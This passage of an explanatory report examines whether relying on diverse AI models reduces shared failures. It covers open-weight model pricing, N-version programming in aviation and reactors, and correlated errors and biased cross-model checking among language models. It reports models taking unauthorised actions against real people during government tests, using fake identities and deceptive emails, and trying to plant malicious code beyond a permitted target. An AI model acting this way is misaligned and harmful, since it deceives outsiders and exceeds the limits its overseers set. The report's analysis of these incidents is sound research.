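GLM-5.3 is more capable still. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). When the testing company Irregular ran 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026), Irregular's best result for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Anthropic, a competitor, considered the model's safeguards weak (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

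Until recently, the models with the weakest safeguards were also much less capable, which limited the damage they could do. These results suggest that this protection is shrinking.

More testing doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during British government tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, Nolan reported. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails, though the testers had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. Customers of the two companies could read about the problem, whereas a fault in an unexamined model may stay hidden until it does harm.

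### Are less-tested models cheaper and less restricted?

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Any company can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price, and they don't have to earn back the cost of training it. Skipped safety tests therefore probably explain little of the low price.

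Open-weight models are not always the cheapest choice. In the 2025 comparison, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). But by spring 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, CAISI found. Across the seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

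The range is wide because developers charge separately for text a model reads, text stored from earlier requests, and text the model writes. They measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored text read again | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text written | $3.48 | $4.50 |

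A customer can't tell from list prices alone which model is cheaper, because the answer also depends on how much of the text the model reads is already stored. For a job that involves reading a million tokens and writing 100,000, V4 Pro costs $2.09 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $1.20 if all the text is new. If 90% of what the model reads is already stored, V4 Pro costs $0.54 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.59.

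The savings are larger compared with the most expensive closed models. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate of as little as a quarter from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Fewer restrictions can attract legitimate users too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because American frontier models declined to help. Studying an attack often requires asking the same questions as planning one, so a developer whose model refuses those questions will lose some defenders to a more permissive competitor.

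### Do customers switch?

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a company that lets programmers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Its data cover many developers on equal terms, but according to MIT Sloan they represent only about 1% of worldwide spending on running models. They exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy from a developer under contract, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. Including direct customers would probably lower the share of open-weight models, while including self-hosted models would raise it.

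Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Open-weight models achieved about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run, but handled only 20% of tokens, MIT Sloan reported. Closed models earned about 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. The average open-weight token therefore brought in about a sixth as much revenue as a closed one.

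Nagle and Yue estimated that moving work to open-weight models wherever it made sense would cut average spending by more than 70%, saving about $25 billion a year. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle (2025) treats this as value that organisations fail to capture. That may be partly right, but customers may also be paying for reliability, support and security that benchmark scores don't measure. Changing models also takes work, because a company has to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and get its lawyers' approval. The savings estimate is itself a large extrapolation from a small part of the market.

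Demirer and colleagues likewise found that the open-weight share of tokens stayed below 30%, even though their data also covered Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which many larger businesses use. Companies responded to falling prices partly by buying better models. Demirer and colleagues reported in a later version of the study that the median score on their intelligence scale, weighted by use, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. That score would have fallen if customers had mainly been moving to weaker models to save money.

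Another study, *State of AI* (2026), reports that open-weight models account for about a third of use. OpenRouter, which profits when customers use many different models, wrote it with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *State of AI* also reports that most of the open-weight traffic is role-play. Mistakes in role-play usually do little harm, although a model with weak safeguards could still harm a vulnerable user.

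Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut raises a model's use by slightly more than 10%, though they call the estimate preliminary. In *State of AI*, a model that is 10% cheaper than another gets only 0.5–0.7% more use. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 37 times as much per token as a small Qwen model and still got far more use. The *State of AI* figure compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better, so it understates the effect of a price cut on a particular model. The estimate from Demirer and colleagues is therefore the better guide to what happens when a developer lowers its price.

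Users also don't adopt every capable new model in large numbers. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks. A month after release, it had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age, and 10% as many as DeepSeek R1. All three models are free to download, so the download price can't explain the difference. OpenAI's reputation may have helped gpt-oss, which is also much smaller and runs on cheaper machines.

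Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a single copy can serve thousands of people or none.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for less-tested ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight, for example, while some closed models have had little outside testing. None of these studies measured how many customers moved from a well-tested model to a poorly tested one.

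### What keeps customers with better-tested models

Large buyers can insist on tests. Under a NIST agreement, CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys for American federal agencies, evaluate models before purchase. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described another programme that will grade models on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train on the questions. Her outlet, Nextgov, also reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, the head of FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, told vendors that were slow to fix security flaws to stay out of government.

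Businesses worry about lawsuits as well as faults. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which provides software without any warranty. If a bank downloads the model and uses it to give a customer bad advice, the bank itself will probably have to pay for the damage. A company that hosts the model can take over some of the risk. Nagle compares this to Red Hat selling support for the free Linux operating system.

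These pressures are weaker for individuals. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that business and government customers tend to be more cautious, while consumers often know much less than the developer about a model's risks. It recommends clearer liability law, support for AI insurance and greater use of government purchasing power.

Stricter buyers mainly protect themselves, and gain little if a model also refuses to help a stranger attack a power station. These pressures don't affect criminals, who may prefer a model with weak safeguards.

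### Choosing a weaker model or having to use one

A company that switches to a cheaper model keeps the savings and can switch back if the model performs poorly. Having several suppliers gives it that option, so it is odd to count the switch as a drawback of having many developers unless the company misjudged the model or the model's faults hurt someone else.

Other customers move because a policy blocks access to the model they prefer. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. Another developer was useful to customers who lost access, even if its model was weaker.

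A rule meant to spread use across suppliers would work differently. Suppose a regulator told banks to send no more than half of their AI work to any one lineage, so that a single fault could not stop them all. Banks that now use only the best model would have to use a weaker one for the rest. The extra mistakes would result directly from the rule, while the benefit would go largely to the financial system as a whole. The regulator could limit the damage by requiring that the alternative models pass a safety evaluation.

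Policy can also steer customers away from cheaper, less-tested models. The US government's voluntary review appears to cover only closed models, and Nolan reported that some smaller developers fear customers will prefer those models because they seem "government-approved".

### Splitting work between two models

Suppose a company handles a million cases a year. Model A fails in 1% of cases and model B in 3%. If the company sends a share *q* of its cases to B, its failure rate is 1% + 2% × *q*. Each model also has a 2% chance per year of a major fault that makes it unusable, independently of the other model.

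| Share of cases sent to B | Ordinary failures a year | Most work that one major fault can stop | Yearly chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 2% |
| 10% | 12,000 | 90% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 50% | 0.04% |
| All | 30,000 | 100% | 2% |

An even split doubles the number of ordinary failures but makes the company 50 times less likely to lose everything in the same year. It also raises the chance of at least one major fault from 2% to about 4%. Each fault then stops only half the work, so the average loss from major faults doesn't change. Splitting therefore helps only if losing everything is much worse than losing half.

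If each ordinary failure costs $10, the even split costs an extra $100,000 a year. If a fault that stops half the work costs $1 million, the split is worthwhile when stopping all the work would cost more than about $7.1 million. That might well be true for a hospital, which could still treat its most urgent patients at half capacity, but probably not for a shop's help desk.

The company can get similar protection more cheaply by sending 10% of cases to B and switching the rest over if A breaks down. The additional ordinary failures then cost $20,000 a year. If the switch is immediate, the arrangement pays for itself when a complete stoppage would cost at least about $1 million. OpenRouter already lets developers name fallback models, according to *Demand for LLMs* (2025). But most businesses don't seem to rely on several models for long. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were trying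 several, but that most still concentrated their use on one.

A backup works only if someone notices the fault. If A starts giving subtly wrong advice, the company won't know to switch, and the bad advice will affect 90% of its cases, compared with half under an even split.

A lower price can offset the cost of some of B's mistakes. If A costs 10 cents per case and B costs 1 cent, splitting the cases evenly between them saves $45,000 a year. That covers the 10,000 extra failures if each costs less than $4.50, which helps explain why buyers choose cheap models more readily for low-stakes work than for work in banks and hospitals.

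Shared faults make the split less valuable. If half of each model's risk of a major fault comes from causes that would disable both, the chance of a complete stoppage is 1% instead of 0.04%. At the same prices for A and B, a complete stoppage would have to cost more than about $12 million to justify an even split.

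## What has design diversity cost and achieved in safety-critical engineering?

In experiments, a majority vote among three separately written programs typically failed 4 to 20 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the gain could have been several hundredfold, but they tend to fail on the same inputs. Three versions cost roughly two to three times as much as one, and engineers still disagree about whether the extra money would be better spent on testing.

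### Several programs and a vote

Spare parts protect a machine against wear, but a spare copy of a program doesn't protect against a bug, because both copies contain the bug and fail on the same input. With design diversity, engineers avoid this by building the same function in several different ways.

N-version programming is the best-known form of design diversity for software. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions receive the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 cases, at least two fail together about 3 times in a million.

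A safety system that only has to shut something down can use two programs, either of which can order the shutdown. It fails to act only when both fail, which would happen once in a million cases on the same assumption.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each student worked alone. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same mistakes from all of them.

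Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the results against those of a 28th program that they trusted. Each program produced 241 results per case, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases.

More than one program failed in 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The published counts give these averages over all possible pairs and trios:

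| Arrangement | Failures per million cases | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 700 | 700 |
| Three programs, majority vote | 37 | 1 |
| Two programs, failing only if both fail | 13 | 0.4 |

Voting made the software about 19 times more reliable on average, instead of more than 600 times. Results varied widely, and some trios did worse than some single programs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for only one of the two angles that would show this. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the pattern.

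### The objections

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used students working alone, tested the programs too little and imposed no proper development process. They also said their own experiments, which had stricter rules, had produced few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. The group had counted identical faults, but unrelated faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. In one UCLA experiment, the average program failed on 27% of its test cases, compared with 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's, although the UCLA cases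 may have been unusually hard.

They also argued that stricter rules can make the versions more alike. One UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little to do differently. A NASA experiment with 20 programs later confirmed that failures were not independent, and one of the UCLA critics worked on it.

A better objection concerns the problem Knight and Leveson chose. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, pointed out that the anti-missile program contains many "or" steps, which return yes if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake about one condition affects the answer only when all the others are false. Since every version receives the same input, mistakes show up in all of them at the same moments.

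Suppose two programs make unrelated internal mistakes with probabilities *a* and *b*, and the other conditions are all false in a share *s* of cases. The programs then fail visibly with probabilities *as* and *bs*, and both fail together with probability *abs*. If their visible failures were independent, they would fail together with probability *abs*². Joint failures are therefore 1/*s* times as common as independence would imply, or 100 times if *s* is 1%. For this reason, Bishop thought this program might be close to a worst case.

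But the NASA programs, which controlled an aircraft's motion sensors, had little room for this effect and still failed together. Bishop reported that a vote among three of them was on average only 4 times more reliable than one program. In a later experiment with better-tested flight-control programs, voting improved reliability about 13 times.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development does not lead to independent failures even if the teams have no contact. The difficulty of an input, *θ*, is the share of programs that fail on it, out of all those that programmers might write to a given specification.

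For any one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability *θ*². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The squared average is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

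Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, and 10% of programs fail on each of the remaining, hard inputs. The average program then fails once in 1,000 cases. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail once in a million cases. In this example they both fail 100 times in a million (1% × 10% × 10%), because when one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

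Programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment also tended to fail on the same cases. A program had a 0.07% chance of failing on a random case, but about a 1.8% chance on a case where another program had failed.

### Forcing teams to work differently

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, *θ*ᴬ or *θ*ᴮ, and the variance becomes a covariance:

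P(both fail) = (average of *θ*ᴬ) × (average of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The two programs can then fail together less often than if they failed independently.

The same hard inputs as before can be divided into two equal groups. With method A, 15% of programs fail on the first group and 5% on the second. With method B, the rates are reversed. Programs of both kinds still fail once in 1,000 cases on average. Two programs written with method A fail together in 125 cases per million, while one program of each kind fail together in 75. Using different methods therefore removes 40% of the joint failures, but nearly all of them would disappear if the programs failed independently.

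This result is hard to use in practice because few managers know which inputs each method handles badly. A different method may also be worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warned in *Modelling software design diversity* that if method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a mixed pair can fail more often than two programs written with method A. With majority voting among three versions, mixing methods can reduce reliability even when all the methods are equally good on average.

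### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often summarise shared causes in a single number. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a system's failures that come from causes it shares with its backups. If two systems each fail with probability *p*, both fail with probability:

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes, which disable both systems at once. The second covers the remaining failures, which the formula treats as independent. With *p* at one in 1,000:

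| Beta factor | Joint failures per million cases | Gain over one system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times |
| 10% | 101 | 10 times |
| 50% | 500 | 2 times |
| 100% | 1,000 | None |

Even a small proportion of shared failures soon dominates the joint failure rate. At a beta factor of 10%, a backup cannot make the system much more than 10 times as reliable, however good it is otherwise. Adding a third system that the shared causes also disable lowers the joint failure rate only from 101 to 100 in a million. Halving the shared causes instead would lower it to about 51.

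Pairs of programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment had a beta factor of nearly 2%. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, two programs have a beta factor of about 10%, even though their programmers share nothing except the problem. A beta factor can therefore come from some inputs being harder than others, as well as from a common part or supplier. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware, where a change in operating conditions can make several components more likely to fail at once.

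The formula is convenient because it needs only one extra number, but someone has to measure that number. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe failures that vary from input to input.

### What extra versions cost

Three versions of a program cost less than three times as much as one, because the teams share a specification and many of the tests. Jean-Claude Laprie and his co-authors estimated in 1990 that three versions cost about 1.8 to 2.7 times as much as one. If each extra version costs 60% as much as the first, for example, the total is 2.2 times the cost of one.

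Littlewood and colleagues (2001) describe other ways that design diversity adds work and delays. The specification needs more care because ambiguities can lead the versions to give different answers. Engineers also have to design the voting, and managers have to coordinate the teams and deal with delays when one of them falls behind.

Two correct programs can also disagree. Bishop gives the example of a railway junction where it is equally safe to stop either of two trains. If one program stops the first train and the other stops the second, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Engineers deal with this by having the programs compare results at fixed points, but this restricts how differently the teams can design them.

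Extra versions save some money on testing because engineers can run them on the same inputs and look for differences, instead of working out the right answers by hand. In a project on nuclear protection software, this method found 31 of 33 separate faults. It cannot find a mistake that leads every version to the same wrong answer.

Language models have recently made writing the code much cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions again as a result. Engineers still have to specify, compare and maintain all the versions.

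### Several versions or one good one

The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality are a better buy than one excellent program. According to *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000), he reasoned that voting brings a larger gain than spending the same money on a single version. He also expected the advantage to grow as reliability targets rose.

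They checked this last claim against two sets of data, with opposite results. When they removed the worst nine or more of Knight and Leveson's programs, the gain from voting rose from 19 times to between 25 and 92 times, which supports Hatton, though these figures rest on very few failures. In the NASA data, voting helped most where single programs failed most often, improving reliability by factors of 12 and 64 in those two conditions but only 2 to 5 in the other four. Nobody can therefore assume that several versions will be better value.

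Knight and Leveson preferred to try other techniques first. They complained that almost none of the university experiments had compared writing extra versions with better testing or formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. If three versions cost 2.25 times as much as one, they should be compared with a single program that has 2.25 times the budget.

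However, testing gets less productive as a program improves, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In a study of large IBM systems, a third of the faults had each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Proving reliability by testing also requires many tests. To be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000 demands.

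Bishop's calculation suggests that developers need both careful work and diversity, because voting between versions reduces risk most when each version is already good. If every faulty version has the same fault, three versions are safe only when at least two have no fault. When each version has a 50% chance of being free of faults, three are no safer than one. At 90%, the risk is between three and four times lower with three versions than with one, and at 99% it is more than 30 times lower.

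Extra versions may also be worth having as insurance. According to Littlewood and colleagues (2001), software quality varies greatly even when developers follow the same process, and a single program may turn out unusually bad. A second version limits the damage if that happens. NASA hired two makers of crew capsules for a similar reason.

### Airbus and Boeing

Regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls to be so rare that they expect none in the lifetime of the whole fleet. Engineers usually take this to mean no more than one failure in a billion hours of flight. No company can test a program for that long, so manufacturers must combine many kinds of evidence.

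Airbus uses different software in the flight computers of its A320, A330 and A340 families. The computers work in pairs, with one controlling the aircraft and the other checking the first. If their results differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. Airbus added this diversity to increase confidence in aircraft that relied on software more than any earlier airliner had, though the regulators' approval did not depend on it.

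Boeing used dissimilar processors in its 777, which protects against a design fault in a chip, but ran a single set of software on them. It considered using different software but decided against it because separate software teams would have had to limit their contact with the engineers who designed the rest of the aircraft. Boeing regarded that contact as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

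Other projects support Boeing's concern. In a German experiment with reactor software, mistakes in the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Separate teams cannot correct one another's work if they all received the same wrong instructions. In the NASA experiment, each team sent the coordinator an average of 150 questions about the specification.

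The record does not show which company chose better. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure traced to a software design fault in a system with diverse versions. Versions in service had sometimes disagreed, but a brief hardware fault can also cause a disagreement, and manufacturers had published little data. Catastrophic software failures are so rare that even a long record without one provides little evidence of how much the extra software contributed.

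### Reactors and railways

Diversity is easier to use where stopping is safe. In the 1980s Swedish State Railways ran two different programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red and a train was delayed. The railway did not need to know which program was right, so it could use two versions instead of three.

The CANDU nuclear reactor, a Canadian design, goes further by having two different computer systems each control a separate shutdown mechanism. The systems don't need a voter, and a fault in one mechanism does not disable the other. But either computer can stop the reactor by mistake. If each does so once every ten years, the operator can expect a false shutdown about every five years.

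Many safety engineers prefer backups that work on different physical principles to several programs that do the same job. A reactor, for example, may have shutdown rods, a neutron-absorbing liquid and a concrete containment building. An error in the specification of one is less likely to disable the others. But Littlewood and colleagues caution that systems with different functions may not fail independently, since their designers may find the same situations difficult.

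Bishop concluded that developing different versions of a program is most worthwhile where the requirements are well established and no different physical method is available, as in railway signalling. Elsewhere, developers may pay for several programs that all implement the same wrong requirements.

### Ethereum's client programs

Ethereum, a public blockchain, is a more recent example. Separate teams write the client programs that its users run, all to one specification. In January 2024 a bug in the Nethermind client stopped computers that used it from processing new blocks of transactions. Computers running other clients kept processing blocks, and the network kept operating.

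Nethermind's small share of users made this possible. Ethereum finalises a block only when validators holding two thirds of the staked currency approve it, and most validators at the time relied on another client, Geth. If the same bug had been in Geth, the network could not have finalised new blocks until users repaired or replaced it. If Geth had accepted an invalid block, its users might have finalised that block. Having several versions protects a network only when enough people use the less popular ones.

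### What does not carry over to AI

In an aircraft or reactor project, a single customer writes the specification, pays every team and can order them to use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the party that imposes different methods a "higher design authority". Frontier AI developers have no such authority over them, so each chooses its own methods, and competition may push them towards similar ones.

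The engineering teams also don't race each other. The customer needs all the versions, so a team gains little by finishing first, and adding a third team doesn't give the other two a reason to test less. The costs in the engineering studies are therefore mainly money and coordination. Having many AI developers brings these costs and also the danger of a faster race.

Engineers also keep a faulty version from acting alone, either by having a voter overrule it or by stopping the system. Rival AI models usually work separately for different customers, so when one customer's model fails, a better model elsewhere doesn't correct it. A deployer can have two models check each other, but it has to arrange and pay for this itself and decide what counts as agreement, which is much harder for a legal opinion than for a railway signal.

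Knight and Leveson could count failures because their specification defined the right answer for every case. A general-purpose model has no complete specification, and people may not recognise its worst failures. Developers can't measure a beta factor for flaws nobody has found.

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to AI because it depends only on some cases being harder than others. Even if two developers shared no data, staff or methods, they should expect their models to fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Real developers are less separate than that, since they train on much of the same internet.

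## How often do rival frontier models fail together?

Rival models fail together much more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. When one model gets an ordinary test question wrong, another company's model of similar accuracy probably misses it too a third to two thirds of the time. Different companies' models have also shown the same harmful behaviour in similar scenarios, but nobody has measured how often they share rare, severe failures.

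### How to measure joint failure

Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 questions with four options each. A gets 200 wrong and B gets 150 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 30 questions. Suppose they are both wrong on 80. If they chose at random among the three wrong options, they would pick the same one on a third of those 80, or about 27. If they pick the same one on 48, they agree 60% of the time when both are wrong.

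Keeping B as a backup for A doesn't help a company on the 80 questions that both models get wrong. Having B check A's answers works better, because the company can spot a problem whenever the two wrong answers differ, and it misses only the 48 identical mistakes.

Researchers often describe the overlap in failures with an error correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models that fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂:

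P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In the example, the correlation is 0.35.

### Shared mistakes on tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer in two public collections of test results. The first, from a Stanford project called HELM that gives many models the same tests, covered 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The second, from the AI company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

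After Kim and colleagues allowed for differences such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face questions. Accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

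Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may make this trend look stronger than it is. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. Good models make few real mistakes, so these questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model rejects unfairly is likely to be rejected by the next model too.

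Forecasts by different companies' models are also alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. The models were already old when the study came out in May 2026, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

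Spiro's measure also overstates how much the models share a flaw. He defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Two forecasters who always answer 50% therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even on coin tosses, which nobody could predict better.

### When one model checks another

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will tend to approve them. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity score that allows for accuracy:

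similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, their similarity score is 0.46. The full version of the score also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every marker gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

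In a comparison of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, models will become worse at checking one another just as people come to rely on them more.

Choosing a checker from another model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

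A checker's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its being different. Under the formula, if two models each accept 20% of false claims and their error correlation is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Suppose one is replaced by a model that accepts 25% of false claims but has an error correlation of 0.26 with the remaining model. The rate falls only to 9.5%.

### Picking models that differ

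A buyer might do better by measuring how differently models behave than by counting companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this on 38 models from 20 providers. They used a file-compression program to compare the models' answers to open-ended questions, without looking at how the models were built. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. The researchers then removed similarity that came only from the texts' length and mix of characters.

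On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The link was modest (an average correlation of −0.22), but it held after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

They also used the measure to choose groups of five models that answered by majority vote. The chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain was small partly because the available models do not differ much.

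### The dispute over baselines

Models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies ignored differences in question difficulty. When they reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

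But the new baseline can hide shared flaws, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost independent. Their correlation appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models, which failed on different questions. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

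Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models really share flaws. The Hugging Face results were clearer because the models formed two groups that matched their origins better than their accuracy or subject strengths. The team concluded that these models share some errors for reasons other than question difficulty. They recommend that researchers justify their choice of models and questions, try several baselines and explain any differences between the results.

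One way around the problem is to measure difficulty by how much people disagree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The questions had already been answered by 100 people, and those that drew more disagreement were treated as harder. A majority vote of the nine models was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the models had erred independently. Difficulty explained at most about a third of this shortfall. However, the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

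The raw overlap in failures is the right measure of how well one model backs up another, because a joint failure leaves a company without a working backup whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing how to reduce the overlap, since different data and methods can remove a blind spot the models share but may not help them with a question that is hard for any model.

### The same misbehaviour in rival models

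Correlations between models' test errors may be a poor guide to correlations in their harmful behaviour. A wrong answer on a test is a failure of ability, whereas a model that takes an action it can recognise as harmful has a different kind of fault.

The best comparison across companies followed the July 2026 tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute put eight Anthropic and OpenAI models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether a model instead tried to plant malicious code in software run by outsiders.

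| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
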